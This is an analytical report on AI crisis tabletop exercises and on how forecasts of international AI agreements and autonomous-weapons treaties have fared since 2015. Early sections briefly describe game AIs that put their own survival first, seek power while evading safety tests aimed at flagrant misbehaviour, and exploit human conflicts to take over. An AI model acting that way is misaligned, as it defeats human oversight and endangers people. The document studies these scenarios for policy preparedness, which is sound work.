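In a tabletop exercise, people act out a crisis as a game, so whether China signs an agreement is up to the person playing China, not the writer of a scenario. Several organisations have run such exercises on advanced AI since 2019. Players sometimes agree to limit AI, but no organiser seems to have published how many games ended that way. The public evidence is mostly facilitators' impressions, players' recollections and summaries of participants' recommendations.

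### How an exercise runs

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, describes a game run by the AI Futures Project. It had about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played his chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. A facilitator guided the players as they chose their characters' actions, while AI improved at the pace described in *AI 2027*.

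Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The result was a system that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. In another of the group's games, the AI sought power within some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour.

Players in this kind of game usually make deals orally, then tell the facilitator what they have agreed. The facilitator decides what follows, including whether anyone discovers cheating. Players rarely have to draft a full treaty or get it through the Senate, so by the standards of a forecasting question, their deal is closer to an announcement than to a treaty in force. A pause that holds for the last two rounds may have lasted only half a year in game time.

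### Intelligence Rising

Academics have been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2019. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Usually four teams play with cards and dice for four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game has gone through five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play and an educational board game, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge research centre CSER. Different groups may therefore have played by different rules.

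*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. It lists the emergence of international agreements, and challenges to their robustness, among the recurring themes. "Recurring" doesn't specify how many games produced an agreement. Forecasters would need that number, as well as the turn in which players reached each agreement, what it limited and whether it survived to the end of the game.

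Facilitators are well placed to notice patterns because they watch many groups, while most players see only one game. But a treaty that collapses dramatically is easier to remember than a game in which nobody proposed one. Avin helped create Intelligence Rising, so the paper is partly a designer's account of his own game. It is decent evidence that players often reach agreements and then have trouble keeping them, but it is not a reliable guide to how often this happens.

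### A pause led by Washington and one led by Beijing

A player in two of the AI Futures Project's games gave the most detailed public explanation of why a deal succeeded or failed. In the first game, the American government was more competent and far more worried about AI than the player expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause worked, and the humans won easily.

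In the second game, China was the competent and worried country. It considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time to change anyone's mind.

In one exercise, China tried to promote a pause, but the United States had more computing power and more international influence. Even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, would not support its counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose Washington. China had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and would not compromise. Conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres holding much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip production even more important. The AI systems exploited the conflicts between people and won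 easily.

The player attributed the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the future is worth 100 points, which the two countries can divide, and both get nothing if AI takes over. Racing carries a 20% risk of a takeover. If there is no takeover, the United States wins the race nine times out of ten, and the winner takes everything. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 = 72 points to the United States and 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 points to China. A safe pause preserves all 100 points, so both countries gain from any division that gives the United States more than 72 and China more than 8.

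A government that ignores the takeover risk will demand more:

| Who takes the risk seriously | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Points left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Only the US | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Only China | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 90 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, American fear widens the range of possible deals far more than Chinese fear does, because the United States, as the leading country, gives up more by stopping. When only China is worried, a deal is still possible if China accepts about nine points. But China's player in the second game was not supposed to accept American dominance, which ruled out such an uneven split.

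Two games are too few to establish this as a general rule. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier, and he wanted to replay the game. The organisers also drew the AI's goals at random, so a luckier draw could have saved the humans in the second game even without a pause. The AI Futures Project recommends a US-China slowdown much like the one in the first game, which gives it a reason to find that result convincing.

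The diplomacy of autumn 2026 looks somewhat more like the second game. Xi asked for coordination on AI safety, and Trump, whose country leads in AI, rejected global regulation. The resemblance is limited because Xi did not ask for a pause and neither government behaves as if superintelligence were nine months away.

### Crisis meetings at RAND

RAND, an American research organisation, runs exercises in which players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The players can recommend seeking an agreement with China, but they cannot conclude one because the exercise ends with their recommendation.

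*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. The players discuss whether that schedule is credible and what the United States would lose if China got there first. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has passed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI. The players must also judge that claim.

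Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back Chinese AI or speed up American AI. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an entente, or general understanding, with China. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The published summary doesn't give the number of players who held each position.

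Some players supported an entente even though the scenario opens with a Chinese attempt to win the race and has players decide only how Washington should respond. More might have favoured one if the exercise had begun with AI systems escaping control in both countries.

Rich Girven, also of RAND, reported 52 two-hour runs of nine such scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or an average of about 13 players per run. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. RAND's later *"Day After" AGI Games* reports "hundreds" of simulations, but these totals do not show how many groups recommended talks with China.

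Other RAND exercises deal more with crisis preparation than with diplomacy. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on a scenario named Viral Uplift, lists capabilities the US government would need, such as better biological surveillance and early warning. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the players came closer to discussing a treaty. After a highly capable open-weight model had spread, they debated whether to share threat information only with trusted countries or also with potential adversaries. The second option resembles the US-China incident channel.

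### Americans and Chinese on the same team

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since October 2019. They had completed 11 rounds by January 2025, when several participants discussed the talks in Brookings's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, said the talks began with simple hypothetical cases, including one on AI and nuclear weapons. At some later meetings, American and Chinese participants played on the same team and had to prevent a war from escalating by accident after an AI system made a mistake.

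Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. Each side also proposed its own scenarios, and the differences showed what each feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone repeatedly stressed keeping humans in charge.

The players in these games faced a danger that both sides wanted to avoid, and neither side had to give up a lead. This design favours agreement about as much as the design of RAND's Two Moonshots favours competition, so the games do not measure how willing the two countries are to limit AI.

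Still, Colin Kahl, who led the American delegation, counted human control over nuclear launches among the participants' areas of agreement, and Biden and Xi later endorsed that principle in November 2024. It is hard to know how much the games contributed, because the participants also exchanged written memos about how AI can fail and spent years on a shared glossary, and the two governments had their own discussions.

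The talks also revealed a disagreement about AGI timelines that can go unnoticed in AI Futures games. Ryan Hass of Brookings had the impression that the Chinese experts were more sceptical about when, or whether, AGI would arrive. Dong Ting of Tsinghua agreed that there was a gap, and said that many Chinese researchers and companies concentrate on practical applications. A player who is told that superintelligence is nine months away can act on it immediately, but a real Chinese leader would first have to believe it, and on this evidence some of the leader's advisers might not.

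### Language models as players

Organisers have started to give some roles to language models. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an AI system play a hostile state against defence attachés from NATO countries in an imagined Arctic crisis. The exercise was meant to test whether the system could behave credibly as a state, according to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a platform that uses language models to play wargames. Its developers have used the platform to let intelligence officers practise working with AI assistants. Neither project concerned an agreement to limit AI.

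Researchers could use language models to play the same treaty negotiation a thousand times at little cost and count the agreements. But the count would depend on the model and its instructions. A model trained to be helpful might compromise more readily than a president would, and running more games would not correct that bias. Before using the count as a forecast, researchers would have to show that the model accepts and refuses deals in roughly the same circumstances as human negotiators.

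### Why the results are not frequencies

Human players are also imperfect stand-ins for heads of state. A player who gives away America's lead doesn't have to answer to voters, generals or technology executives, which could make players too willing to compromise. It could also make them too willing to take risks, since nobody dies if the deal fails. RAND's use of real policymakers helps because they know how such decisions are made, but they still have nothing at stake in the game.

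A game's rules matter at least as much as its players. Players have a reason to pause if the designer makes AI takeover likely, and to race if the first country to reach AGI is rewarded. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyses the US-China race with mathematical models instead of players. Adding existential and systemic risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation. This result helps clarify what cooperation requires, but it doesn't show whether the real governments perceive those risks.

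Games also compress time. If a 30-minute round stands for three months, the four years that Oliver Guest expected a US-China agreement to take would fill 16 rounds, or eight hours of play. A game that starts nine months before superintelligence would have only three rounds. Players can still agree on a pause in that time because they skip most of the drafting, ratification and preparation for inspections. Starting so late makes a negotiated treaty look too hard, but skipping these steps makes it look too easy, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

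Organisers generally accept that their games do not yield probabilities. Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Schneider said the aim was to understand the most dangerous possibilities and find ways to avoid them, not to predict the future. Intelligence Rising is meant to get decision-makers to test their assumptions. An improbable starting crisis does not matter much for those purposes. The finding that Brazil might be too afraid of Washington to support a Chinese proposal is worth following up even if it came from a single game.

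Some people use exercises to make forecasts, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did for *AI 2027*. This is reasonable if they used the games to find moves they had overlooked, but less reasonable if they treated the outcomes as a sample of what governments would do.

Forecasters could learn more from a larger experiment than from the two AI Futures games. Organisers could play the same opening twenty times, with Washington as the alarmed government in ten games and Beijing in the other ten, and publish every result. If the players agreed on a pause in eight of the first ten games and two of the second ten, that would be fairly good evidence that American alarm matters more than Chinese alarm under those rules. It would not show how likely either government is to become alarmed.

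## How earlier expectations since 2015 turned out

Since 2015, most deadlines for AI agreements that needed the consent of rival military powers have passed without an agreement. Several smaller steps happened roughly on time, or without anyone having set a date for them.

### Which expectations to score

Only forecasts with a probability get a Brier score here, because official targets and campaign demands are dates by which someone wants a result, not predictions that it will happen by then. People often ask for things they consider unlikely, so a missed target doesn't make the person who set it a bad forecaster.

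An expectation also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute (2015) published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 20,000 people signed it, including almost 3,000 AI and robotics researchers, but the letter set no date. Two years later, AI researcher Toby Walsh said he was "actually quite confident that we will ban these weapons", according to AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017). His prediction can't be scored either, because it has no deadline and even a ban in 2050 would make it correct.

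The original wording of a deadline matters because people tend to weaken deadlines when they repeat them. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states "conclude, by 2026" a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations, a much easier target.

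| Stated | Expectation | Kind | Deadline | Result by late November 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Treaty on autonomous weapons | Campaign demand | End of 2019 | Missed | – |
| Summer 2018 | About six of the top ten AI companies pledge not to develop such weapons | Forecast, 96 people | November 2018 | Two did | – |
| 2021–2022 | US nuclear review says only humans may authorise nuclear use: 78% | Forecast, 41 people | End of 2023 | Happened in October 2022 | 0.048 |
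| March 2023 | Six-month pause in training the most powerful AI | Campaign demand | Immediately | Missed | – |
| July 2023 | Treaty on autonomous weapons | Official target | End of 2026 | Out of reach: talks extended to 2028 | – |
| 2023 | Risk awareness moment: 60% | Forecast, one author | 2026 | Disputed | 0.16 or 0.36 |
| November 2023 | Scientific report on AI before the next summit | Official target | May 2024 | Met | – |
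| May 2024 | Proposed thresholds for severe AI risks | Official target | February 2025 | Missed | – |
| October 2024 | US and China party to an AI treaty: 1% | Forecast, size unknown | Before 2025 | Did not happen | 0.0001 |
| September 2025 | Agreement on red lines for AI | Campaign demand | End of 2026 | Not met, five weeks left | – |
| November 2025 | Joint commitment by three AI developers to constrain capabilities: 0.5% | Forecast, 59 people | Before 2026 | Did not happen | 0.00003 |

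### Autonomous weapons and the 2019 deadline

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. Governments have discussed such weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

In December 2016, 123 countries agreed to begin formal discussions on a possible ban, according to UNSW's *Beware the killer robots* (2017). Human Rights Watch (2017) called the decision a breakthrough. In April 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) told delegates that a new protocol to the convention "could be concluded by the end of 2019" if they agreed that November to start negotiating. The number of countries calling for a ban had risen that week from 22 to 26, and China had said for the first time that it wanted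 to negotiate one. But China confirmed to the campaign that its ban would cover only the use of the weapons, not their development.

There were already good reasons to doubt the end-2019 date. Voice of America's *Call growing for treaty to ban killer robots* reported that France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States had explicitly rejected moves to prohibit the weapons. In November 2018, states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* blamed on the consensus rule. The date depended on that mandate, so anyone following the talks could have given up on the date a year in advance.

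In June 2019, delegates considered a proposal to spend another two years working towards "developing a framework". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) called this weak and predicted that if the talks produced no action, keeping the issue inside the convention for two more years would be impossible, because states that wanted a treaty would pursue it elsewhere. That November, most of the states that spoke supported continuing the talks until a conference at the end of 2021, according to the Campaign's *Report on Activities CCW November 2019* (2020).

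The 2021 conference failed too. Fortune (2021) quoted a treaty supporter who saw the failure as a chance for the 60-odd countries in favour of a ban to start a separate process without a consensus rule. The UN held informal consultations in New York in 2025, but the main talks remained in Geneva. The campaign's prediction was therefore wrong, or at least far too early.

### The 2026 target

Guterres set his target in July 2023. That October he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly urged states to negotiate a treaty by 2026, as Human Rights Watch (2023) reported. He repeated the date in May 2025, and in August 2026 the two again called for a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

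The expert group that met under the convention from 2024 to 2026 had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so the convention could hardly have produced a finished one by the end of 2026. Three and a half years is long enough to negotiate some arms control treaties, but the group's task was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI notes. It was supposed to spend all three years deciding what a text might contain, without deciding whether the text would bind anyone.

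By late 2026, the group had reached consensus on some elements, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), and 163 states had backed a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations. The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

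Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened over the last two days. The first proposal, which a majority supported, was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On Friday this became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, the text was a plan to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but its legal force was undecided. Russia still objected, and an hour and a half later "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

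Løvold, who works for treaty supporters, calls the result non-committal. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. There is some progress, since the expert group may now write an instrument rather than just list its elements, and can recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol. But each member state keeps its veto, and the countries that have resisted a treaty since 2018 include two of the main military powers.

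If members adopted a protocol at the end of 2028, it could not take effect before mid-2029, because the convention requires the consent of twenty states and then a six-month wait. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) points out that, in the meantime, wars such as those in Ukraine and Gaza are testing grounds for the weapons. A later treaty would have to deal with weapons that armies already rely on.

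Forecasters and analysts were more realistic than the official target. In December 2024, 46 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition* (2021) gave an 11% chance that the United States would sign a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons before 2031. By October 2025, 48 forecasters gave it a 5% chance. The passing of time alone would have lowered the figure only to about 9.5%, so forecasters had become more pessimistic. That same month, Liu's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) predicted "a long road ahead".

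The boldest forecast came in a software vendor's newsletter. About seven months before the conference, Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything* (2026) put the chance of a treaty by the deadline at "realistically zero". The prediction was specific and correct, but it was easy to make by then. It would have been impressive only if made in 2023, before the expert group had its mandate.

Support for rules kept growing throughout these failures. In April 2018, 26 countries wanted a ban, and by November 2026 about 100 wanted binding rules. These positions differ slightly, but support clearly grew several times over without removing a single veto. A forecaster who relied on the number of supporters would therefore have been too optimistic at every stage.

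### The pause letter and the AI watchdog

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. It asked all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not pause quickly. Neither happened, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained more powerful models in the following years.

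A much weaker version of this demand became a forecasting question. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* required only that one of the three developers announce, before 2026, a pause of any length on all training above some size for safety reasons. Anthropic's chief executive announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, three and a half years after the letter. This shows that a company can move towards a demand long after the date has passed, though it does not count as a successful forecast because the letter made no prediction.

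Other proposals in 2023 took the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. In May, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence "eventually". In June, Guterres backed a similar watchdog for AI. Neither said when such a body might be created, but forecasters soon gave dates.

In December 2024, 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) gave a 50% chance that such an agency would be established before 2030, equivalent to a steady chance of about 13% a year. At that rate, there was only a 24% chance of an agency by now, so its absence is weak evidence against their forecast. The same yearly rate would now give about a 35% chance of an agency before 2030.

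Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* looks worse. At one point, 20 traders put the chance at 64% that an IAEA-like body would have legal force by the end of May 2027. The body does not need to include the United States or China, but countries would still have to draft, sign and bring into force its founding treaty within six months. A related market, listed on Manifold's *Which country or union will be the first to open*, showed an 8% chance of a similar watchdog in London by 1 January 2026. London did not get one, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.0064.

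### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government organised the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to get governments to acknowledge the risks of AI together, not to negotiate a treaty. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging those risks. The hosts also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to appear before the next summit. An interim version came out days before that summit opened in Seoul in May 2024.

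At the Seoul summit, twenty-seven countries and the EU said they aimed to develop proposals for risk thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris. Each threshold would specify the point at which an AI system's risks become severe unless its developer adds safeguards. The thresholds could have been a first step towards common limits, although China did not join the statement. But the declaration from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 ended with another non-binding declaration.

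The summits therefore delivered about what their hosts had promised at the start, but disappointed people who expected them to lead to limits. Keeping the original promise required only scientists and a willing host, while agreeing on thresholds would have required governments to say which of their own companies' products might be too dangerous.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent people, called on governments to agree on red lines and have strong enforcement mechanisms operating by the end of 2026. That left 15 months, and talks on AI red lines had not begun. Of the nine agreements whose durations appear in the earlier table, perhaps only the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which had no inspectors, went from formal talks to entry into force in close to that time.

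With five weeks left, governments could still meet part of the demand. At the G20 summit in December, Trump and Xi might put in writing their understanding about human involvement in military decisions, and a generous judge could count that as one red line. They could not set up enforcement by December 31. A two-country text would also not meet the terms of Manifold's question about a three-country AI treaty, which has the same deadline.

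The call's backers may never have expected governments to meet its deadline. Campaigners choose early dates partly because a distant one puts no pressure on anybody. That is sensible campaigning, but it means forecasters shouldn't treat the date as evidence of when an agreement could arrive.

### Forecasts with a probability

In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that the United States and China would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2025. The two countries were not party to such a treaty by then, so the forecast has a Brier score of (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001.

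Metaculus also publishes a baseline score, which compares a forecast with a guess of 50%. For a Yes or No question, it is

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ *q*)

where *q* is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that happened. A guess of 50% scores 0 and perfect certainty scores 100. Metaculus averages the score over the time that the question was open. The treaty forecast scored 98.2, according to Metaculus, which corresponds to a steady forecast of about 1.2%.

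That is close to the maximum, but the question was easy. Someone who knew that treaties take years, but nothing about either government, could have scored about as well. Nearly everyone gave a very low probability, so the group's combined forecast was barely better than its typical member's. Its peer score, which compares forecasters with each other, was only 1.0.

The question that linked a treaty to a TikTok ban adds almost no further evidence. Its 1% forecast for a treaty after a ban or forced sale also has a Brier score of 0.0001, but the two 1% forecasts were about nearly the same event and should not be counted as separate successes. In *US-China AI Treaty?*, Metaculus annulled the 5% forecast for a treaty without a ban because the condition was not met, so forecasters' view that a ban made a treaty less likely is untested.

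The clearest error in the table was on a question about companies, where forecasters expected too much cooperation. In the summer of 2018, 96 people forecast how many of the top ten AI companies would pledge not to develop lethal autonomous weapons (Metaculus user Anthony, 2018, *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to*). Their combined forecast was 6.23, and the answer was two. Companies had publicly promised restraint that year, and forecasters may have assumed that others would quickly follow.

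Another group was rightly cautious about voluntary restraint. In Metaculus' *Will the AI's major professional society take a position on "killer robots"?*, fifteen forecasters gave a 17% chance that the main professional society for AI would take a position on such weapons. It did not, which gives a Brier score of 0.029. The forecast is not in the table because it has no date.

A joint commitment to voluntary restraint by three AI developers also did not happen in 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus had given it a 0.5% chance, for a Brier score of 0.00003, while those on Manifold had given it 14% at about the same time, for a score of 0.02.

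On the other hand, forecasters were slightly too cautious about nuclear weapons. On Metaculus' *By 2024, will the next Nuclear Posture Review explicitly affirm* (2021), they gave a 78% chance that the next official review of US nuclear policy would explicitly reserve decisions on nuclear use for humans. The review did so in October 2022. The US government could do this alone and gave up nothing it wanted. Two years later, Biden and Xi jointly endorsed the same principle. Answering 1% to every question in the table would have given a Brier score of 0.98 on this one, where 1 is the worst possible, so assuming that nothing will happen is a bad rule for steps that one government can take alone.

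The AI Pathways workshop forecast a 10% chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 without a moderate catastrophe, and a 30% chance with one. The government required developers to report very large training runs for a time, but did not restrict them. The forecast's score is therefore 0.01, or 0.09 if any incident before the deadline met the workshop's loose definition of a catastrophe.

### Whether the risk awareness moment came

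The Bristol report's 60% estimate is the hardest to score, because Guest's definition of a risk awareness moment requires only that extreme measures become possible.

There is a reasonable argument for Yes. The report predicted that the moment would come through large advances in AI and "warning shot" incidents, and both have happened. In 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two AI models, the head of a leading developer announced a slowdown, and the presidents of both countries discussed AI risks. All of this would have seemed extreme in 2023. Since the definition doesn't require anyone to adopt extreme measures, the lack of a treaty doesn't show that the answer is No.

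The argument for No is that the people with the power to adopt extreme measures still reject them. Trump opposed global regulation of superintelligence in November 2026, after months of incidents. The two governments' written agreements contain no limits. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the United States and Russia resisted even promising to negotiate on autonomous weapons. A measure that the president rules out is hardly possible in Guest's sense, even if members of Congress support it.

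A stricter forecast of government alarm had also failed when last checked. State of AI, an investor's review of the field, predicted that a specific deepfake or attack by an AI agent would prompt an emergency debate at the UN Security Council or urgent NATO consultations. A scheduled debate would not count. By July 2026, AI incidents had led to letters from Congress and briefings for agencies, but not to an emergency debate or urgent consultations.

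The deadline is also ambiguous. If "by 2026" meant before 1 January 2026, the Hugging Face attack and the two summits came too late to count, and the case for No is much stronger. The 60% also applied only if the moment had not already come in 2023, so someone who thinks it had should annul the forecast, as Metaculus did with the second TikTok question.

No seems the better answer for the United States, mainly because the warning shots came and the president's position did not change. The report's 60% estimate therefore scores (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. If the answer were Yes, the estimate would score (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. With a No, even the low end of the report's 48% to 72% range would score 0.23, only slightly better than a 50% forecast.

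This one judgement affects the average Brier score more than all the others together. The other three scored forecasts in the table average 0.016, and adding the Bristol estimate raises that to 0.05 if the answer is Yes and 0.10 if it is No.

### Progress that nobody had scheduled

The record is better than it looks from deadlines alone, because several useful steps never had a widely known deadline. Nobody seems to have published a dated probability for any of the following four steps before it happened.

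The Council of Europe finished its AI convention in about two years, which is fast for a binding treaty, although its negotiators had meant to finish about six months earlier. The Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons went further than China had previously gone in public. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, only eleven months after governments had promised one. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, although many specialists had expected little more than a statement of principles.

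In the decade after 2015, governments concluded an AI treaty and accepted at least one common principle, so a forecast that they would do neither would have been wrong. But none of the four steps restricts how companies in the United States or China train AI. The UN panel assesses evidence, the channel will carry warnings, and the convention still isn't in force. The four steps are evidence that diplomacy on AI can move quickly when it requires little of the leading powers.

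These cases are missing from forecasting platforms because people write questions about dramatic events, such as a US-China treaty or a global watchdog, and seldom about the creation of an advisory panel. So when modest progress comes sooner than people expected, there is usually no recorded forecast to show that they were too pessimistic.

### Whether the errors lean one way

All the demands and most of the official targets in the table were too early. This is only weak evidence that people are too optimistic about AI agreements, because the sample is biased. Officials and campaigners announce dates for things they want, while people who expect no agreement rarely attach a year to that view. The missed deadlines therefore mostly reflect how soon supporters want a treaty.

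The failures also overlap. The 2019 and 2026 deadlines for autonomous weapons are closer to one eight-year failure than to two separate ones, because they concerned the same talks, with the same consensus rule and several of the same opponents.

Probability forecasts are better evidence because the forecasters were trying to be accurate, but there are too few of them. Forecasters were too optimistic about company pledges, probably too optimistic about a risk awareness moment, and a little too pessimistic about the nuclear review. They gave the US-China treaty a 1% chance and the developers' joint commitment a 0.5% chance, and neither happened. If each had really had a 10% chance, there would still have been an 81% chance (0.9²) that neither happened, so these two results can't show whether the forecasts were accurate or at least ten times too low.

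The outcomes differ more clearly according to whose consent was needed. One government could write its own nuclear policy, and scientists could write a report for a willing host. The autonomous weapons treaty needed the consent of Russia and the United States, and it missed each deadline. The main exception is the Biden-Xi statement, in which two rivals agreed, but only on a principle that already suited both. When judging a new deadline, it is probably more useful to ask which governments could block the agreement, and what they would give up by accepting it, than to discount all forecasts for optimism.

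## How accurate forecasts of rare diplomatic outcomes are

Too few forecasts of AI agreements have reached their deadlines to show how good the forecasters are. Forecasts of other political events provide a larger sample, in which skilled forecasters often beat both random guessing and the assumption that nothing will change. But most of that evidence comes from questions that closed within a year. There is much less evidence on how well forecasters predict treaties several years away, or whether they can tell a 3% chance from a 9% one.

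### Experts looking up to 25 years ahead

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts, mostly about events one to five years away. The experts struggled to beat both specialists from other fields and a simple rule that leaders and policies would keep changing at their usual rate. The book did not show that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", according to Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, although the non-profit Long Now Foundation repeats that popular summary.

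The 2024 paper scores much longer-range forecasts from the same project. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists in each subject with the other participants. The last column shows the score someone would have got by always forecasting the events' overall frequency, which nobody could have known in advance.

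| Average Brier score | Specialists | Other participants | Always stating the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. The nuclear specialists were mainly better at telling likely cases, such as Pakistan, from unlikely ones. That skill is less useful for forecasting a single US-China treaty, because there is no set of countries to compare.

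Errors grew with the time horizon, by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders. They may have grown because more events happen in a longer period, rather than because forecasters lost skill. One of the 42 nuclear questions had resolved Yes after five years, and five had after 25. The Brier score from always predicting no change would therefore have worsened from 0.02 to 0.12, while the participants' average error grew by only about 0.04 over the same 20 years.

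Tetlock and colleagues also describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast a risk adds up. A 4% chance each year amounts to about 34% over ten years, but someone who anchors on the first few years may give a much lower number. This tendency could make the long-range forecasts of an AI treaty too low even if the short-range ones are right.

The study can't show whether people are accurate at very low probabilities. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Someone who believed the chance was 1% therefore gave the same answer as someone who believed it was 4%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero.

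### Forecasting tournaments

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won the US intelligence tournament that produced the superforecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of volunteers answered about 500 forecasting questions, most of which closed within a year. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary participants looking 100 days ahead.

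Good teamwork contributed to these results, and so did giving the best forecasters extra weight. The project also "extremized" its combined forecasts, meaning that it moved them further from 50%. As the Long Now Foundation reports from a talk by Tetlock, if everyone puts the chance at around 66%, the real chance is probably higher. One common formula replaces the crowd's probability *p* with

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

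where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 1.5, a crowd forecast of 9% becomes 3%.

Making a combined forecast more extreme makes sense if each forecaster knows something the others don't, because their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, but not if they have all read the same reports about a summit. Most of what the public knows about the US-China talks comes from a few official statements, so there is little reason to make the 9% that Metaculus forecasters gave a frontier AI limit more extreme.

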